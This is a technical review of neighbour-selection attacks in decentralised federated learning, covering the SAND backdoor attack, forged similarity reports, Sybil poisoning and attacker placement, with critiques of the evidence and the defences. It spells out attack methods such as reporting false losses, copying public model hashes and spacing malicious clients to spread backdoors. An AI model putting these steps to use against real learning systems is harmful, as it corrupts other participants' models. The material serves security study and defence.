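# Neighbour-selection attacks in decentralised federated learning

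## How clients choose neighbours when there is no server

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that never leave the devices or organisations holding them. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of a model on their own records and share only its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinarily, a central server collects these copies, averages them and sends the result back for another round. In decentralised federated learning there is no server, so each participant, or client, exchanges models directly with a few other clients, called its neighbours, and averages them itself. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, list two practical advantages: no machine has to download and store every client's model, and a single failure doesn't halt training for everybody.

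A server can compare all the models it receives, but in decentralised learning a client sees only its neighbours' models, so it matters a good deal who those neighbours are. An attacker who wants to damage or steer a particular client's model has a reason to become one of its neighbours, and a neighbour-selection attack is any method of arranging that. How hard this is depends on the rule honest clients use to choose their neighbours.

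### One training round

Most systems repeat the same loop. A client trains its current model on its own data for a fixed number of passes, or epochs. It settles on a set of neighbours by whatever selection rule the system uses, exchanges models, and replaces its own model with an average of that model and the ones that arrived. The average is the starting point for the next round. (Some systems average first and train afterwards, which changes little over hundreds of rounds.)

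If client *i* receives *n* models and weights them all equally, each parameter of its new model is

w_i(new) = (w_i + w_1 + … + w_n) / (n + 1)

If a client averages its own model equally with those of three neighbours, each neighbour supplies a quarter of the result, and an attacker who controls two of the three supplies half. Federated averaging, the other common rule, weights each model by the number of examples used to train it.

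### Why it matters who the neighbours are

The choice of neighbour matters because clients' data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), which here means that the distribution differs from client to client. If it were the same for every client, all clients would be learning the same thing and any neighbour would do as well as any other. Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues (2024), in *On the effects of similarity metrics in decentralized deep learning*, classify the ways the distributions can differ. Under covariate shift the inputs differ, as when two hospitals use different X-ray machines but would diagnose the same patient alike. Under label shift the mix of answers differs, as when one phone owner photographs mostly dogs and another mostly birds. Concept shift is a worse problem, because the same input has different correct answers for different clients, as with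 personal preferences. Under domain shift both the inputs and their relation to the answers differ.

Averaging can go wrong in all these cases because the average of two good models may not be good. If one client fits a straight line to data that follow y = 2x and another to data that follow y = −2x, the average of their correct slopes is zero, which fits neither client's data. Listo Zec and colleagues ran a larger version of this with 99 clients in three groups, each with its own linear rule. The mean squared error was about 30 for clients that trained alone and 9.4 for those that mixed only with their own group. Clients that mixed at random averaged about 1,495, with enormous variation between runs.

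That is an extreme case, and poorly matched neighbours do less harm with image data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the same researchers split clients into five groups with two classes each. Training alone gave 77.1% accuracy, random mixing 82.7%, and mixing only within the right group 87.4%, so poorly matched neighbours were still better than none. This result can't be relied on in general. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) points to evidence that mixing models across dissimilar medical institutions can leave a participant worse off than training alone.

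### Fixed graphs and random gossip

In the simplest scheme, the designers choose every client's neighbours by fixing a communication graph before training starts. Two clients exchange models if an edge joins them. *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange* (2026) lists fully connected networks, rings and grids as the usual shapes. A client may also use only some of its edges in a given round, as in *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), where a parameter between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of its neighbours that it contacts. To reach a particular client on a fixed graph, an attacker must already have an edge to it or obtain one.

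In random gossip, a client's partners change over time. *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* (Onoszko, Karlsson and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of it as a baseline. Each client, at a random moment, sends its model to another client that it picks at random. The receiver does not choose who sends to it. It saves the models that arrive until it has a set number (20 in the paper's experiments), then averages them with its own and trains again. Clients need a list of others to pick from, and in large networks a peer sampling protocol can provide each client with a small list that keeps changing.

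### Selection by similarity

In random gossip, many exchanges are with clients whose data are of no use to the receiver. The obvious remedy is to look for clients with similar data. *Smart Sampling* (2024) supports this with a theoretical argument that a client should look for a set of neighbours on whose data any model would have nearly the same loss as on the client's own. (Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training is meant to reduce it.) But the data are private, so a client has to estimate the similarity from something else.

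In PENS, a method by Onoszko and colleagues, each client collects ten models, runs them on its own training data and merges the two with the lowest loss. After 200 rounds, it keeps as permanent neighbours the clients whose models it has merged more often than chance would predict, and gossips at random among them. They tested this on 100 clients, half holding CIFAR-10 images the right way up and half holding them upside down. PENS reached 57.8% accuracy, against 54.7% for random gossip. An "oracle", given from the start the list of which clients share a distribution, reached 58.1%.

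A permanent list of neighbours is a weakness when the search phase makes mistakes. As an improvement, Listo Zec, Ekblom and colleagues (2022) proposed decentralised adaptive clustering (DAC) in *Decentralized adaptive clustering of deep nets is beneficial for client collaboration*. In DAC, each client keeps a probability for every other client and revises these probabilities throughout training, rather than fixing a list. The best-known attack on neighbour selection targets DAC.

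At the start all of client *i*'s probabilities are equal. In each round it draws a handful of clients (five in the experiments) according to its current probabilities, without drawing anyone twice. It sends its model to each client *k* that it has drawn, and client *k* computes the loss of that model on *k*'s own training data. The similarity score is the inverse of this loss:

s_ik = 1 / ℓ(w_i; z_k)

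where w_i is the model of client *i* and z_k the data of client *k*. A low loss means a high score. Client *i* then turns its scores into new probabilities with a softmax, a function that makes any list of numbers positive and makes them sum to one:

p_ik = exp(τ · s_ik) / Σ_j exp(τ · s_ij)

The parameter τ sets how strongly the client favours high scores. At τ = 0, the client ignores scores and draws at random, and as τ grows, it concentrates on the single best candidate. The client updates its probabilities for the next round's draw, then averages its model with those of the clients it drew this round and trains the result on its own data.

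Here is a small case. Client *i* has three candidates, and its model has losses of 0.5, 1 and 2 on their data.

| Candidate | Loss | Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

At τ = 1, clients still choose candidate C regularly, but at τ = 3 they almost never do. The DAC experiments used τ = 30, which makes even small differences in loss matter. At that setting, a candidate with a loss of 1.0 is about 15 times as likely to be picked first as one with a loss of 1.1.

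In a large network, a client will never draw most of the others, so it has no scores for them. DAC fills these gaps with two-hop estimates. If client *i* has never drawn client *j* but has drawn clients that have dealt with *j*, it copies the score for *j* from whichever of them is most similar to itself. (The paper's formula prints "arg min", which would pick the least similar client, but the accompanying text makes clear that the most similar is intended.) With 100 clients in four unequal groups, dropping the estimates cut accuracy from 49.5% to 46.5% in the most unusual group, the 20 clients with upside-down images.

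With four equal groups, each holding CIFAR-10 images at a different rotation, DAC averaged 49.7% accuracy, against 48.2% for PENS and 43.8% for random mixing. With the four unequal groups, its mean across groups was 53.9%, slightly below the 54.1% for random mixing. The benefit went almost entirely to the minority group with upside-down images, where random mixing reached only 46.5%.

Later papers do not all define the score in the same way. The 2024 comparison by Listo Zec and colleagues still evaluates client *i*'s model on client *k*'s data, but writes the loss as a sum over all of *k*'s examples. Taken literally, this would shrink the score of a client with several hundred examples by a factor of several hundred, and the same τ would then barely distinguish between clients. The discrepancy in *Stuck in the SAND*, where Jeter, Vu and colleagues present the attack they devised on DAC, has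 more serious consequences. Their formula matches the original, but in their argument they assume that the victim runs the attacker's model on the victim's data, as in PENS. The attacker would then have to build a model that performs well on data the attacker has never seen. Under the original definition, the candidate computes and reports the loss, so an attacker could just report a false value.

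Clients can also choose neighbours by the cosine similarity of their models' parameters, which is 1 when the parameter vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the 2024 comparison, this measure often identified the right partners more reliably than loss did, especially when clients had few examples.

### Selection by dissimilarity

*Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (Ioannou, 2025) presents DissDL, a system in which a client looks for neighbours whose models differ from its own. DAC prefers similar models because its goal is different. It tests each client's model on data like that client's own, whereas DissDL tests every model on one shared test set because it aims for a model that works for the whole population. A client that has seen only cats and trucks learns most towards that aim from clients that have seen everything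 else.

Each DissDL client receives models from a fixed number of other clients, and every five rounds it adds one sender and drops one. It scores candidates by cosine similarity, computed for each layer of the network and then averaged. It draws the new sender with probability proportional to exp(−β · similarity), which favours dissimilar models. It draws the sender to drop with the sign reversed, so similar models are more likely to be dropped. Clients learn about each other from their senders, each of which passes on its model, the identifiers of the clients it knows and its similarity to them.

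A client uses these reports to estimate its similarity to clients whose models it has never received. If its similarity to *y* is 0.9, and *y* reports a similarity of 0.8 to *z*, the client multiplies the two to get 0.72 for *z*, and it averages such products over up to five recent reports. In this example, the true cosine similarity between the client and *z* can be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98, even when everyone is honest.

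With 16 clients and three senders each, DissDL beat a form of random gossip by 1.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant (2026), in a paper with the same title, developed the system into Morph and tested it with 100 clients. Morph reached 68.9%, close to the 69.3% of a fully connected network, while random gossip reached 60.8% and a fixed graph 61.5%. Morph also adds a few random neighbours to the dissimilar ones, because clients that choose only by score can split into separate clusters.

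Selecting neighbours on evidence does not always beat choosing them at random, however. In *SAGE*, Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026) had each client pick a single neighbour per round, and compared several selection rules over twelve combinations of dataset, graph and degree of non-IID data. The rules that always acted on their evidence did worse than random gossip in all twelve. When the candidates are nearly equal, the ranking is mostly noise, and the number of test examples needed to tell the best from the runner-up quadruples each time the gap between them halves. The DAC experiments had sharply separated groups, which are the easiest to rank correctly. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a client should select only when the differences between candidates are large enough to detect.

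### What a client takes on trust

All of this assumes that the other clients follow the protocol. A Byzantine client is one that may deviate from it in any way, such as by lying about a loss, sending a doctored model or keeping silent. Poisoning means sending models, or training on data, designed to damage or steer other clients' models. The attacker may want only to make those models worse, or may have a more specific aim, such as planting a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. The model can perform normally on everything else, so its owner may not notice the backdoor.

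An attacker must be a client's neighbour to poison it through averaging, and the selection rules above leave three openings for this. One is that clients assume, without checking, that each identity is a separate participant. A single attacker can run several identities, called Sybils, and creating them may cost almost nothing. In a network of 90 honest clients, an attacker with 90 Sybils will fill about half of all neighbour places under random gossip. Werthenbach and Pouwelse call a link between a Sybil and an honest client an attack edge.

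A client also trusts that claims of similarity are true. In the worked example, candidate C had a loss of 2 and a probability of 0.14 at τ = 1. If C reports a loss of 0.25 instead, its score rises to 4 and its probability to 0.84. Client *i* cannot repeat the calculation because it does not have C's data. With two-hop estimates and DissDL's similarity reports, the client also trusts statements about third parties.

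Finally, a client assumes that its list of candidates is unbiased. The DAC experiments avoid the issue by letting every client reach every other, while DissDL builds the list from what neighbours pass on. If those neighbours belong to the attacker and mention only its other identities, the client may end up in an eclipse whatever selection rule it uses. In an eclipse, all of a victim's neighbours belong to the attacker, so everything it averages with its own model comes from one source.

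## Attacks that imitate the victim

Most rules for choosing neighbours on evidence favour clients that resemble the one choosing, so an attacker can get chosen by resembling its victim. It can earn this similarity by building a model that is close to the victim's, or forge it by publishing a false loss, code or other statistic that makes its model look closer than it is. A client that checks its neighbours' claims may catch a forger, but not an attacker with earned similarity, because that attacker's claims are true.

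The best-known example of earned similarity is the selection attack via neighbour deception (SAND), which Jeter and colleagues presented at SecureComm, a network security conference.

### How SAND works

A single malicious client wants to plant a backdoor in one particular victim's model. The victim can ignore the attacker, so the attacker needs a model that carries the backdoor and that the victim will still choose. Jeter and colleagues assume that the victim will choose a model that performs well on its private data. The victim's own model has learned from those data, and in DAC the attacker can obtain it just by sampling the victim.

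An exact copy of the victim's model would be a very strong candidate for selection. The victim has just trained that model on its own data, so few other models in the network are likely to have a lower loss on that data. But a copy does no harm, since averaging two identical models changes nothing. The SAND attacker therefore starts each round with the victim's latest parameters and trains them further on poisoned examples, which teach the model to respond to the trigger. The resulting model is still close to the victim's, but it has moved some way towards a backdoored one.

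Averaging weakens the change. Let w be the victim's parameters and w + δ the attacker's, where δ is what the poisoned training has added. Suppose the victim averages its model equally with those of five neighbours, and suppose for simplicity that the four honest ones also have parameters w. The new model is then

(5w + (w + δ)) / 6 = w + δ/6

and only a sixth of the change gets through. The attacker can try again in the next round, starting from a model that already contains part of the backdoor. If it aimed at the same backdoored model every time and honest training undid none of its work, four merges would take the victim about half of the way there and ten would take it 84% of the way. Honest training does undo some of it, so the attacker has to keep its place.

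The attacker faces a trade-off. More training on poisoned examples, or a higher learning rate, makes δ larger and the backdoor stronger, but it also moves the model away from the victim's and lowers its chance of selection. If the victim scores each candidate by running the candidate's model on its own data, DAC's formula shows roughly how steep the trade-off can be. If the best honest candidate has a loss of 1.0 on the victim's data and the victim's own model has a loss of 0.9, then with τ = 30, the setting in the DAC experiments, an exact copy of the victim's model is about 28 times as likely as the honest candidate to come first in the draw. If the poisoned training raises the copy's loss to 1.0, the two are equally likely to come first. At 1.1, the copy is a fifteenth as likely as the honest candidate. Jeter and colleagues describe the trade-off but do not measure it, because their selection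 counts cover only one configuration of the attacker's training.

### Which selection rules a copy would deceive

Copying probably does not work against DAC itself, because the score that Listo Zec and colleagues defined depends on the candidate's data, not its parameters. If the attacker reported its loss honestly, its poisoned examples would at first count against it, since a clean model does not give the attacker's intended answers on them. Once the victim had absorbed some of the backdoor, its loss on those examples would fall, and the published rule could then select the attacker more often. SAND assumes the reverse order, in which more frequent selection leads to a successful backdoor.

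Copying is much better suited to attacking PENS, because each PENS client runs the models it receives on its own data. It should also work against several newer rules. *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT* (2025) lists methods that compare clients by the distance between their parameters (BALANCE) or between compressed sketches of their models (Sketchguard), by distance and loss together (UBAR), and by the cosine similarity of their gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters (DisPFL and PFedDST). An exact copy is at distance zero from the original, so it would rank first under any rule based on distance between parameters or sketches, and a lightly altered copy would rank near the top. Copying is less certain to work against rules that compare gradients, because gradients depend on the attacker's data as well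 as its parameters.

BALANCE's distance test is meant as a defence against Byzantine clients, and it should exclude a crude attacker that sends noise. It would admit an attacker that imitates the victim, but it would limit how far the attacker's model could differ from the victim's. Imitation would be counterproductive against systems such as DissDL and Morph, which select dissimilar neighbours. An attacker would instead want a model unlike the victim's, which is easier to produce.

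All of this follows from the definitions of the rules. Jeter and colleagues ran their attack only on DAC and random gossip.

### What happened to the victims' models

The experiments used networks of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 clients, each with one attacker, and trained each network for 100 rounds. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The attacker could train for ten more epochs than the other clients and change its learning rate and training set size. These allowances are reasonable because no client can see how another trains.

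Jeter and colleagues measure success by backdoor accuracy, which is how often the victim's model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. On CIFAR-10 it exceeded 60% and sometimes approached or reached 100%. On Fashion-MNIST it began at 100%, but accuracy on ordinary images rose during training and eventually overtook it. On both datasets backdoor accuracy fluctuated from round to round, which they attribute to the attacker's interactions with other clients. The backdoor persisted even though the victim did not choose the attacker in every round.

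Jeter and colleagues gave the attacker 200, 300, 400 or 500 extra training examples. With more examples, backdoor accuracy reached 100% sooner and stayed higher in later rounds. With 500 extra examples on Fashion-MNIST, ordinary accuracy never overtook backdoor accuracy. They attribute the gain to stronger memorisation of the backdoor, but their use of federated averaging may also have contributed, because its standard form gives more weight to clients with more examples. If every client had 400 examples, as in the original DAC experiments on CIFAR-10, the model of an attacker with 500 extra would have 31% of the weight in an average of six models instead of 17%.

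They then kept the 500 extra examples, constrained the attacker's parameters to smaller and more even values, and varied the share of poisoned examples in its training data from 10% to 90%. Under random gossip, the share made almost no difference. Under DAC on Fashion-MNIST, a 10% share was enough for the backdoor to reach 100%.

Jeter and colleagues often judge the attack by whether backdoor accuracy exceeds accuracy on ordinary images. This is a strange test because a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so both figures can be high at once. The test is also easy to pass on CIFAR-10, where DAC averaged only about 50% accuracy in its original experiments. Still, a ten-class model that had not learned the trigger would give the attacker's answer only about a tenth of the time if it guessed at random, so there is little doubt that the backdoors were implanted.

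It is much less clear that the backdoor took hold because the attacker imitated the victim. It also took hold under random gossip, where imitation gains the attacker nothing. If each client takes five models per round, a victim that chooses at random will take the attacker's about 26 times in 100 rounds when there are 20 clients, and about five times when there are 100. It will also average in models from other clients that have already absorbed some of the backdoor. This exposure was evidently enough to implant the backdoor, which casts doubt on the remedy that Jeter and colleagues propose, because it relies on choosing neighbours more randomly.

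Earlier work supports this. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) compared several ways for an adversary to choose which clients to control. The choice mattered considerably while the models were still improving, but once they reached 97% accuracy, the backdoor was highly successful even with clients picked at random. The SAND paper claims to present, "to the best of our knowledge", the first attack on decentralised federated learning, but the 2023 paper is earlier, since the SAND paper cites publications from 2024. SAND may still be the first attack to target the choice of neighbours by imitation.

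### How often clients chose the attacker

The direct evidence for deception is a table comparing how often clients selected the attacker with how often they selected one arbitrary client. These are the counts under DAC. The last column gives the maximum possible count, reached if every other client selected the same client in all 100 rounds.

| Clients | Attacker, CIFAR-10 | Arbitrary client, CIFAR-10 | Attacker, Fashion-MNIST | Arbitrary client, Fashion-MNIST | Largest possible |
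|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 392 | 335 | 419 | 296 | 1,900 |
| 40 | 5,459 | 4,052 | 5,306 | 3,929 | 3,900 |
| 60 | 17,581 | 16,349 | 22,094 | 19,073 | 5,900 |
| 80 | 46,406 | 45,409 | 48,358 | 37,461 | 7,900 |
| 100 | 101,792 | 82,816 | 96,723 | 93,254 | 9,900 |

The attacker's count is higher in all ten comparisons, by a factor of 1.02 to 1.42. Under random gossip, the factor ranges from 0.96 to 1.10, and the attacker's count is higher in five comparisons and lower in five. These results are the best evidence in SAND's favour. If the attacker were no different from the client it is compared with, its count would be higher in all ten comparisons only about once in a thousand tries.

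But most of the DAC counts cannot be numbers of selections. From 40 clients upwards, every DAC count exceeds the largest possible number, and with 100 clients the attacker's count on CIFAR-10 is more than ten times that maximum. The counts also grow with the size of the network, rising about 260-fold on CIFAR-10 between 20 clients and 100. They should stay level, because if every client selects five others per round, the average client receives five selections per round however many clients there are, or 500 over the whole run. The gossip counts do stay level. All twenty lie between 471 and 535, and chance alone would scatter them by about 20 either side of 500. The program may also have counted something else for DAC, such as each use of a client in its two-hop estimates, but this is a guess.

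Only the 20-client row contains possible figures, and they don't support the claim of deception. The attacker's counts there, 392 and 419, are lower than its counts under random gossip in a network of the same size, 528 and 493. If clients under DAC also selected five others each, the average count was again 500, so the attacker was selected less often than the average client, and the arbitrary client even less often.

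A comparison with a single client can mislead, because selection by similarity can produce very uneven counts even without an attacker. *Benchmarking topology and collaboration in Decentralized Machine Learning* describes a feedback loop, "collaborator collapse", in which users who select purely by similarity may keep selecting the same collaborator. In such a network, the gap between two honest clients might easily be as large as the gaps in the table, but Jeter and colleagues give no variance with which to check this.

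Even correct counts would not show whether the attack worked, because they cover the whole network and the attacker was imitating one victim. Suppose that in a network of 100 clients the attack worked perfectly, so that the victim selected the attacker in all 100 rounds instead of the five or so expected by chance, while everyone else behaved as before. The attacker's total would rise from about 500 to about 595, a factor of 1.19. Several of the factors under DAC are larger than this and several are smaller, but it is impossible to tell from any of them how often the victim selected the attacker.

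Besides imitating the victim, the attacker trained for longer than the honest clients and on poisoned data. Separating the effect of imitation from the effects of these differences would require a second attacker that trained in the same way without starting from the victim's parameters, and a count of the victim's own selections over repeated runs. It would also require knowing how the images were divided among the clients, which the description of the set-up omits. If every client had a similar mix of images, all of them would have looked similar to the victim, and imitation would have made little difference.

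The principle behind SAND is sound for selection rules that test or measure the candidate's own model. The experiments show that a single client can plant a backdoor in a decentralised network, but they do not show that imitation made the victim choose the attacker more often.

### Similarity by forgery

Lying about a model takes less effort than altering it to imitate the victim's, and it is possible whenever the selection rule uses a figure that the candidate supplies. DAC's loss is such a figure. At τ = 30, a candidate that reports a loss of 0.5 is about ten trillion times as likely to be drawn first as one that honestly reports 1.0. The attacker does not need to obtain the victim's model, and it faces no trade-off between being selected and doing damage, because the reported loss stays the same however much damage it builds into its parameters.

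Codes that stand in for models are open to the same kind of lie. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *WPFed*, describe a system, which they later renamed TPFed, whose clients never exchange parameters. Each client publishes a locality-sensitive hash on a blockchain, a shared public record. Such a hash is a short string of bits computed from the model so that similar models tend to get similar strings. The distance between two clients is the number of bits in which their strings differ, and client *i* gives candidate *j* the weight

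w_ij = s_j · exp(−γ · d_ij)

where d_ij is the distance, γ sets how much distance counts, and s_j is the share of the clients ranking *j* that place it among their best performers. Each client takes the candidates with the highest weights as its neighbours.

Suppose the victim's code is 10110010. An honest client with similar data has 10110110, which differs in one bit, and the attacker's true code, 01011010, differs in four. With γ = 0.5 and equal rankings, the honest client's weight is 0.61 times the ranking score and the attacker's is 0.14 times. But the victim's code is public, so the attacker can publish 10110010 as its own. Its distance is then zero and its weight equals the full ranking score, which is more than the honest client's. The attacker still needs a decent ranking, which forging the code doesn't improve, because the ranking depends on how its model performs for others.

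Ye and colleagues anticipated this, and a client in their system compares its neighbours' predictions with its own on reference data. In their simulation, accuracy held steady against forged codes with this check and dropped sharply without it. They argue that an attacker cannot produce predictions that match the victim's on data private to the victim. This holds for an attacker that has copied only a code, but one that had the victim's parameters could match the predictions almost perfectly, because its model would be nearly identical. TPFed makes those parameters hard to obtain, because clients exchange predictions instead. In a system that exchanges parameters, this kind of check would catch an attacker that had forged its similarity but not one whose model really was similar to the victim's.

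In DAC's two-hop estimates, a client relies on its most similar contact to supply scores for clients it has never sampled. An attacker that passes for the victim's most similar contact can therefore also recommend accomplices.

### Newer work on both kinds of attack

Attackers can forge more than similarity. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) considers mobile devices whose connections change as they move, and which learn about the network partly from one another's reports. A Byzantine client can invent links, hide honest clients or replay old reports to influence the choice of partners before anyone examines its model. Vaishnav and colleagues point out that defences that filter models usually act only after a peer has entered the neighbourhood. Their system, DMTT, screens these reports first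 and then tests how well each remaining peer's model suits the client's data.

The experiments on DMTT simulated 100 clients, between 10% and 80% of them Byzantine, using two sets of recordings from wearable sensors, UCI HAR and PAMAP2. Honest clients kept an accuracy above 86.2% on UCI HAR and 82.9% on PAMAP2, and gave the attackers' models no weight. The attackers' lie was easy to detect, however. DMTT checks that a client which has just delivered a message to *i* also lists *i* among its connections. Each attacker claimed to be connected only to other attackers, so it failed this check in every round. An attacker that added the victim to its list would pass, and some other part of the system would have to catch it. The attackers also poisoned their models with random noise, so the experiments are weak evidence of how DMTT would handle a model built to resemble the victim's.

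Earned similarity has a recent parallel in ordinary federated learning, where a server selects the updates. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) presents an attack on Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that malicious updates will differ from the rest. The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients and cannot see the honest updates or the server's scores. But its data is similar to the honest clients' data, so it trains on clean examples to estimate an honest update and keeps its backdoored update close to that estimate. A SAND attacker has an easier task because it receives the victim's actual parameters.

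*User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes an attacker that follows the protocol and collects honest models as any participant would. The attacker then sends compromised updates designed to isolate honest users' models and reduce their influence. The aim differs from SAND's, but both attacks exploit the fact that, without a server, clients have to share their models with one another.

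None of these papers reruns the SAND experiments or disputes them. *BackDFL* (2026) is a benchmark that compares backdoor attacks and defences in decentralised federated learning. Its attacker controls 15% of the clients by default and knows their data and aggregation rules, but the communication graph is fixed. The benchmark can therefore measure how a malicious neighbour affects a model, but not how an attacker becomes a neighbour.

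## Attacks that use invented identities and chosen positions

If honest clients rarely choose an attacker's client, the attacker has two options that don't depend on resembling the victim. It can create more clients, and it can try to occupy the positions in the network from which a poisoned model spreads fastest.

### What extra identities buy

Sybils appear in the lists from which honest clients choose neighbours. Suppose a client has 99 honest candidates and draws five neighbours at random each round. If the attacker has one identity, the client draws it in 5% of rounds. With 10 Sybils, the client draws at least one in 39% of rounds, and with 99 Sybils, it draws at least one in 97%. With 99 Sybils, all five neighbours would be Sybils in about 3% of rounds.

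Sybils also give the attacker more weight in each average. If a victim has three Sybil neighbours and two honest ones, the Sybils supply half of the models it averages, counting its own. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, point out that a model's share of the average limits its influence only if something restricts the size of the changes a client can send. Under plain averaging, a single attacker can multiply its change before sending it, and the attackers in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* multiplied theirs by ten. Extra identities therefore help the attacker most when a defence caps each neighbour's contribution.

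Third, the attacker can reach more victims by creating more Sybils. Connection speed or a system rule limits how many links a client can maintain, but each Sybil has its own allowance.

However, extra identities don't bring extra computing power. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker can train only one malicious model per round, so all its Sybils send much the same model. Their defence, SybilWall, relies on this similarity. They acknowledge that an attacker with a lot of hardware, such as a click farm, could train a different model for each Sybil.

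### The Spread Sybil Poisoning attack

Werthenbach and Pouwelse defined a standard attack for testing defences, called Spread Sybil Poisoning. The attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to any honest clients, but no client can have more than a fixed number of links. Every honest client also has at least one honest neighbour, which rules out an eclipse attack.

The attack's main parameter is φ, the average number of attack edges per honest client. With N honest clients, there are φN attack edges in total, rounded up. The attacker distributes them as evenly as possible, so each honest client gets φ edges, rounded either down or up. No Sybil has more than one link to the same client.

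If φ is not a whole number, the attacker must choose which clients get the additional edges. It wants every honest client to be close to an attack edge, so that the poison travels a shorter distance, but also wants the edges far apart, so that honest clients are less likely to compare two Sybils' models. Finding the best arrangement is impractical in large networks, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse approximate it with K-medoids, an algorithm that divides the clients into clusters and picks the most central client in each.

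They distinguish three cases:

- **Dense (φ ≥ 2):** every honest client has links to at least two different Sybils.
- **Distributed (ε < φ < 2):** at least one honest client has a link to no more than one Sybil.
- **Sparse (φ ≤ ε):** attack edges are few and far apart, and an honest client has one with probability φ.

The boundary at 2 matters because a client can notice that Sybils' models are alike only if it has at least two Sybil neighbours. Werthenbach and Pouwelse give no value for ε, so the boundary between distributed and sparse attacks is undefined.

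Their experiments used 99 honest clients and a limit of eight links per client. At φ = 1.5, the formula gives 148.5 attack edges, which rounds up to 149. Fifty clients then have two attack edges each and 49 have one. Eighteen Sybils could supply only 144 edges, so the attacker needs at least 19. The same calculation for other values of φ gives these figures:

| φ | Attack edges | Attack edges per honest client | Fewest Sybils | Case |
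|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 2 | Sparse or distributed, depending on ε |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 13 | Distributed |
| 1.5 | 149 | 1 or 2 | 19 | Distributed |
| 2 | 198 | 2 | 25 | Dense |
| 4 | 396 | 4 | 50 | Dense |

Werthenbach and Pouwelse compared several aggregation rules on Fashion-MNIST at φ = 1 and φ = 4. At φ = 1, several resisted the attack, including one that takes the median of each parameter. At φ = 4, most of them failed. If attack edges count towards the limit of eight links, Sybils make up at least half of every client's neighbours at φ = 4, so a rule that depends on an honest majority no longer works. SybilWall and FoolsGold, an older defence that also checks for models that are too similar, appeared unaffected.

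The attacker needs so few Sybils because it decides who links to whom. If honest clients chose five neighbours at random each round, the attacker would need 42 Sybils rather than 19 to give each honest client an average of 1.5 Sybil neighbours. It also couldn't spread them evenly, and about one honest client in six would have no Sybil neighbour in a given round. An attacker that could bias the peer sampling protocol would need fewer than 42.

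### Why position matters

A poisoned model has less effect the further it travels, because each client along the way averages it with other models. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of a chain of five clients. The client at one end gives its only neighbour's model a weight of 1/2, but a model from the far end passes through three other clients first and arrives with a weight of 1/54. An attacker who controls only a few clients therefore wants them close to as many honest clients as possible.

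One approach is to take over the best-connected clients. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* tested this in networks of 60 clients, three of which (5%) were malicious. The attackers chose clients at random or by one of four measures of their position in the graph. Three of these measures worked well: the number of links, PageRank (originally a way of ranking web pages), and effective network size, which favours clients that bridge separate groups. When the models had reached 90% or 93% accuracy on ordinary images, backdoors planted from these positions succeeded about twice as often as those planted from random ones, but the gap closed as training continued.

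The experiments used a random graph, a small-world graph (where most clients are only a few steps apart) and a scale-free graph (where a few hubs have very many links). The scale-free graph was the most vulnerable, and the paper attributes this to the hubs. But that graph also had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world graph and 166 in the random one, so its greater vulnerability may be due to hubs, density or both.

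Taking over the most central clients can be wasteful if they are close together and poison the same neighbours. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed MaxSpAN-FL, which spreads the attackers out. It assigns every client a region of the clients nearest to it. With 25 clients and five attackers, each region contains about five clients. The attacker picks its first position at random, then repeatedly adds the client whose region overlaps least with the regions already covered. In a second version, an attacker may then move to a more central neighbour, with a probability that depends on the shape of the graph.

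Most of the experiments used 25 clients training on Fashion-MNIST, 20% of them malicious. The attackers altered their training data to make the models less accurate. In sparse geometric graphs, where clients link to others within a certain distance, the honest clients' final accuracy was 20.6% under MaxSpAN-FL and 19.9% under the hopping version. Random placement lowered it to 21.4%, so spreading the attackers out reduced final accuracy only slightly more. Choosing the most central clients as attackers was much less effective and left accuracy at 34.3%.

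Piaseczny and colleagues also added up the accuracy lost over the whole of training, a measure on which faster attacks score higher. Their strategies beat random placement by 17.2% in the sparsest geometric graphs and 21.8% in the densest, but were about 1.8% worse in the graphs of medium density. Their largest reported advantage was 678.6% over the next best strategy, in a network of 25 clients with two attackers. This is far larger than the other results, probably because the other attacks had almost no effect there. In one set of scale-free graphs, random placement beat all the other strategies, although the paper describes the advantage of its own strategies as consistent.

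### Calculating the best positions

The most recent of these studies replaces rules of thumb with a calculation. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, define a score called Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI), which measures how much of the attackers' models honest clients absorb over a fixed number of rounds:

Φ = (1/|H|) · Σ_{i∈H} Σ_{k∈B} Σ_{t=1…T} (W^t)_ik

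Here H is the set of honest clients, B the set of attackers, T the number of rounds, and W the matrix of weights that clients give one another's models. The entry (W^t)_ik is the weight of client *k*'s model in client *i*'s model after *t* rounds of averaging.

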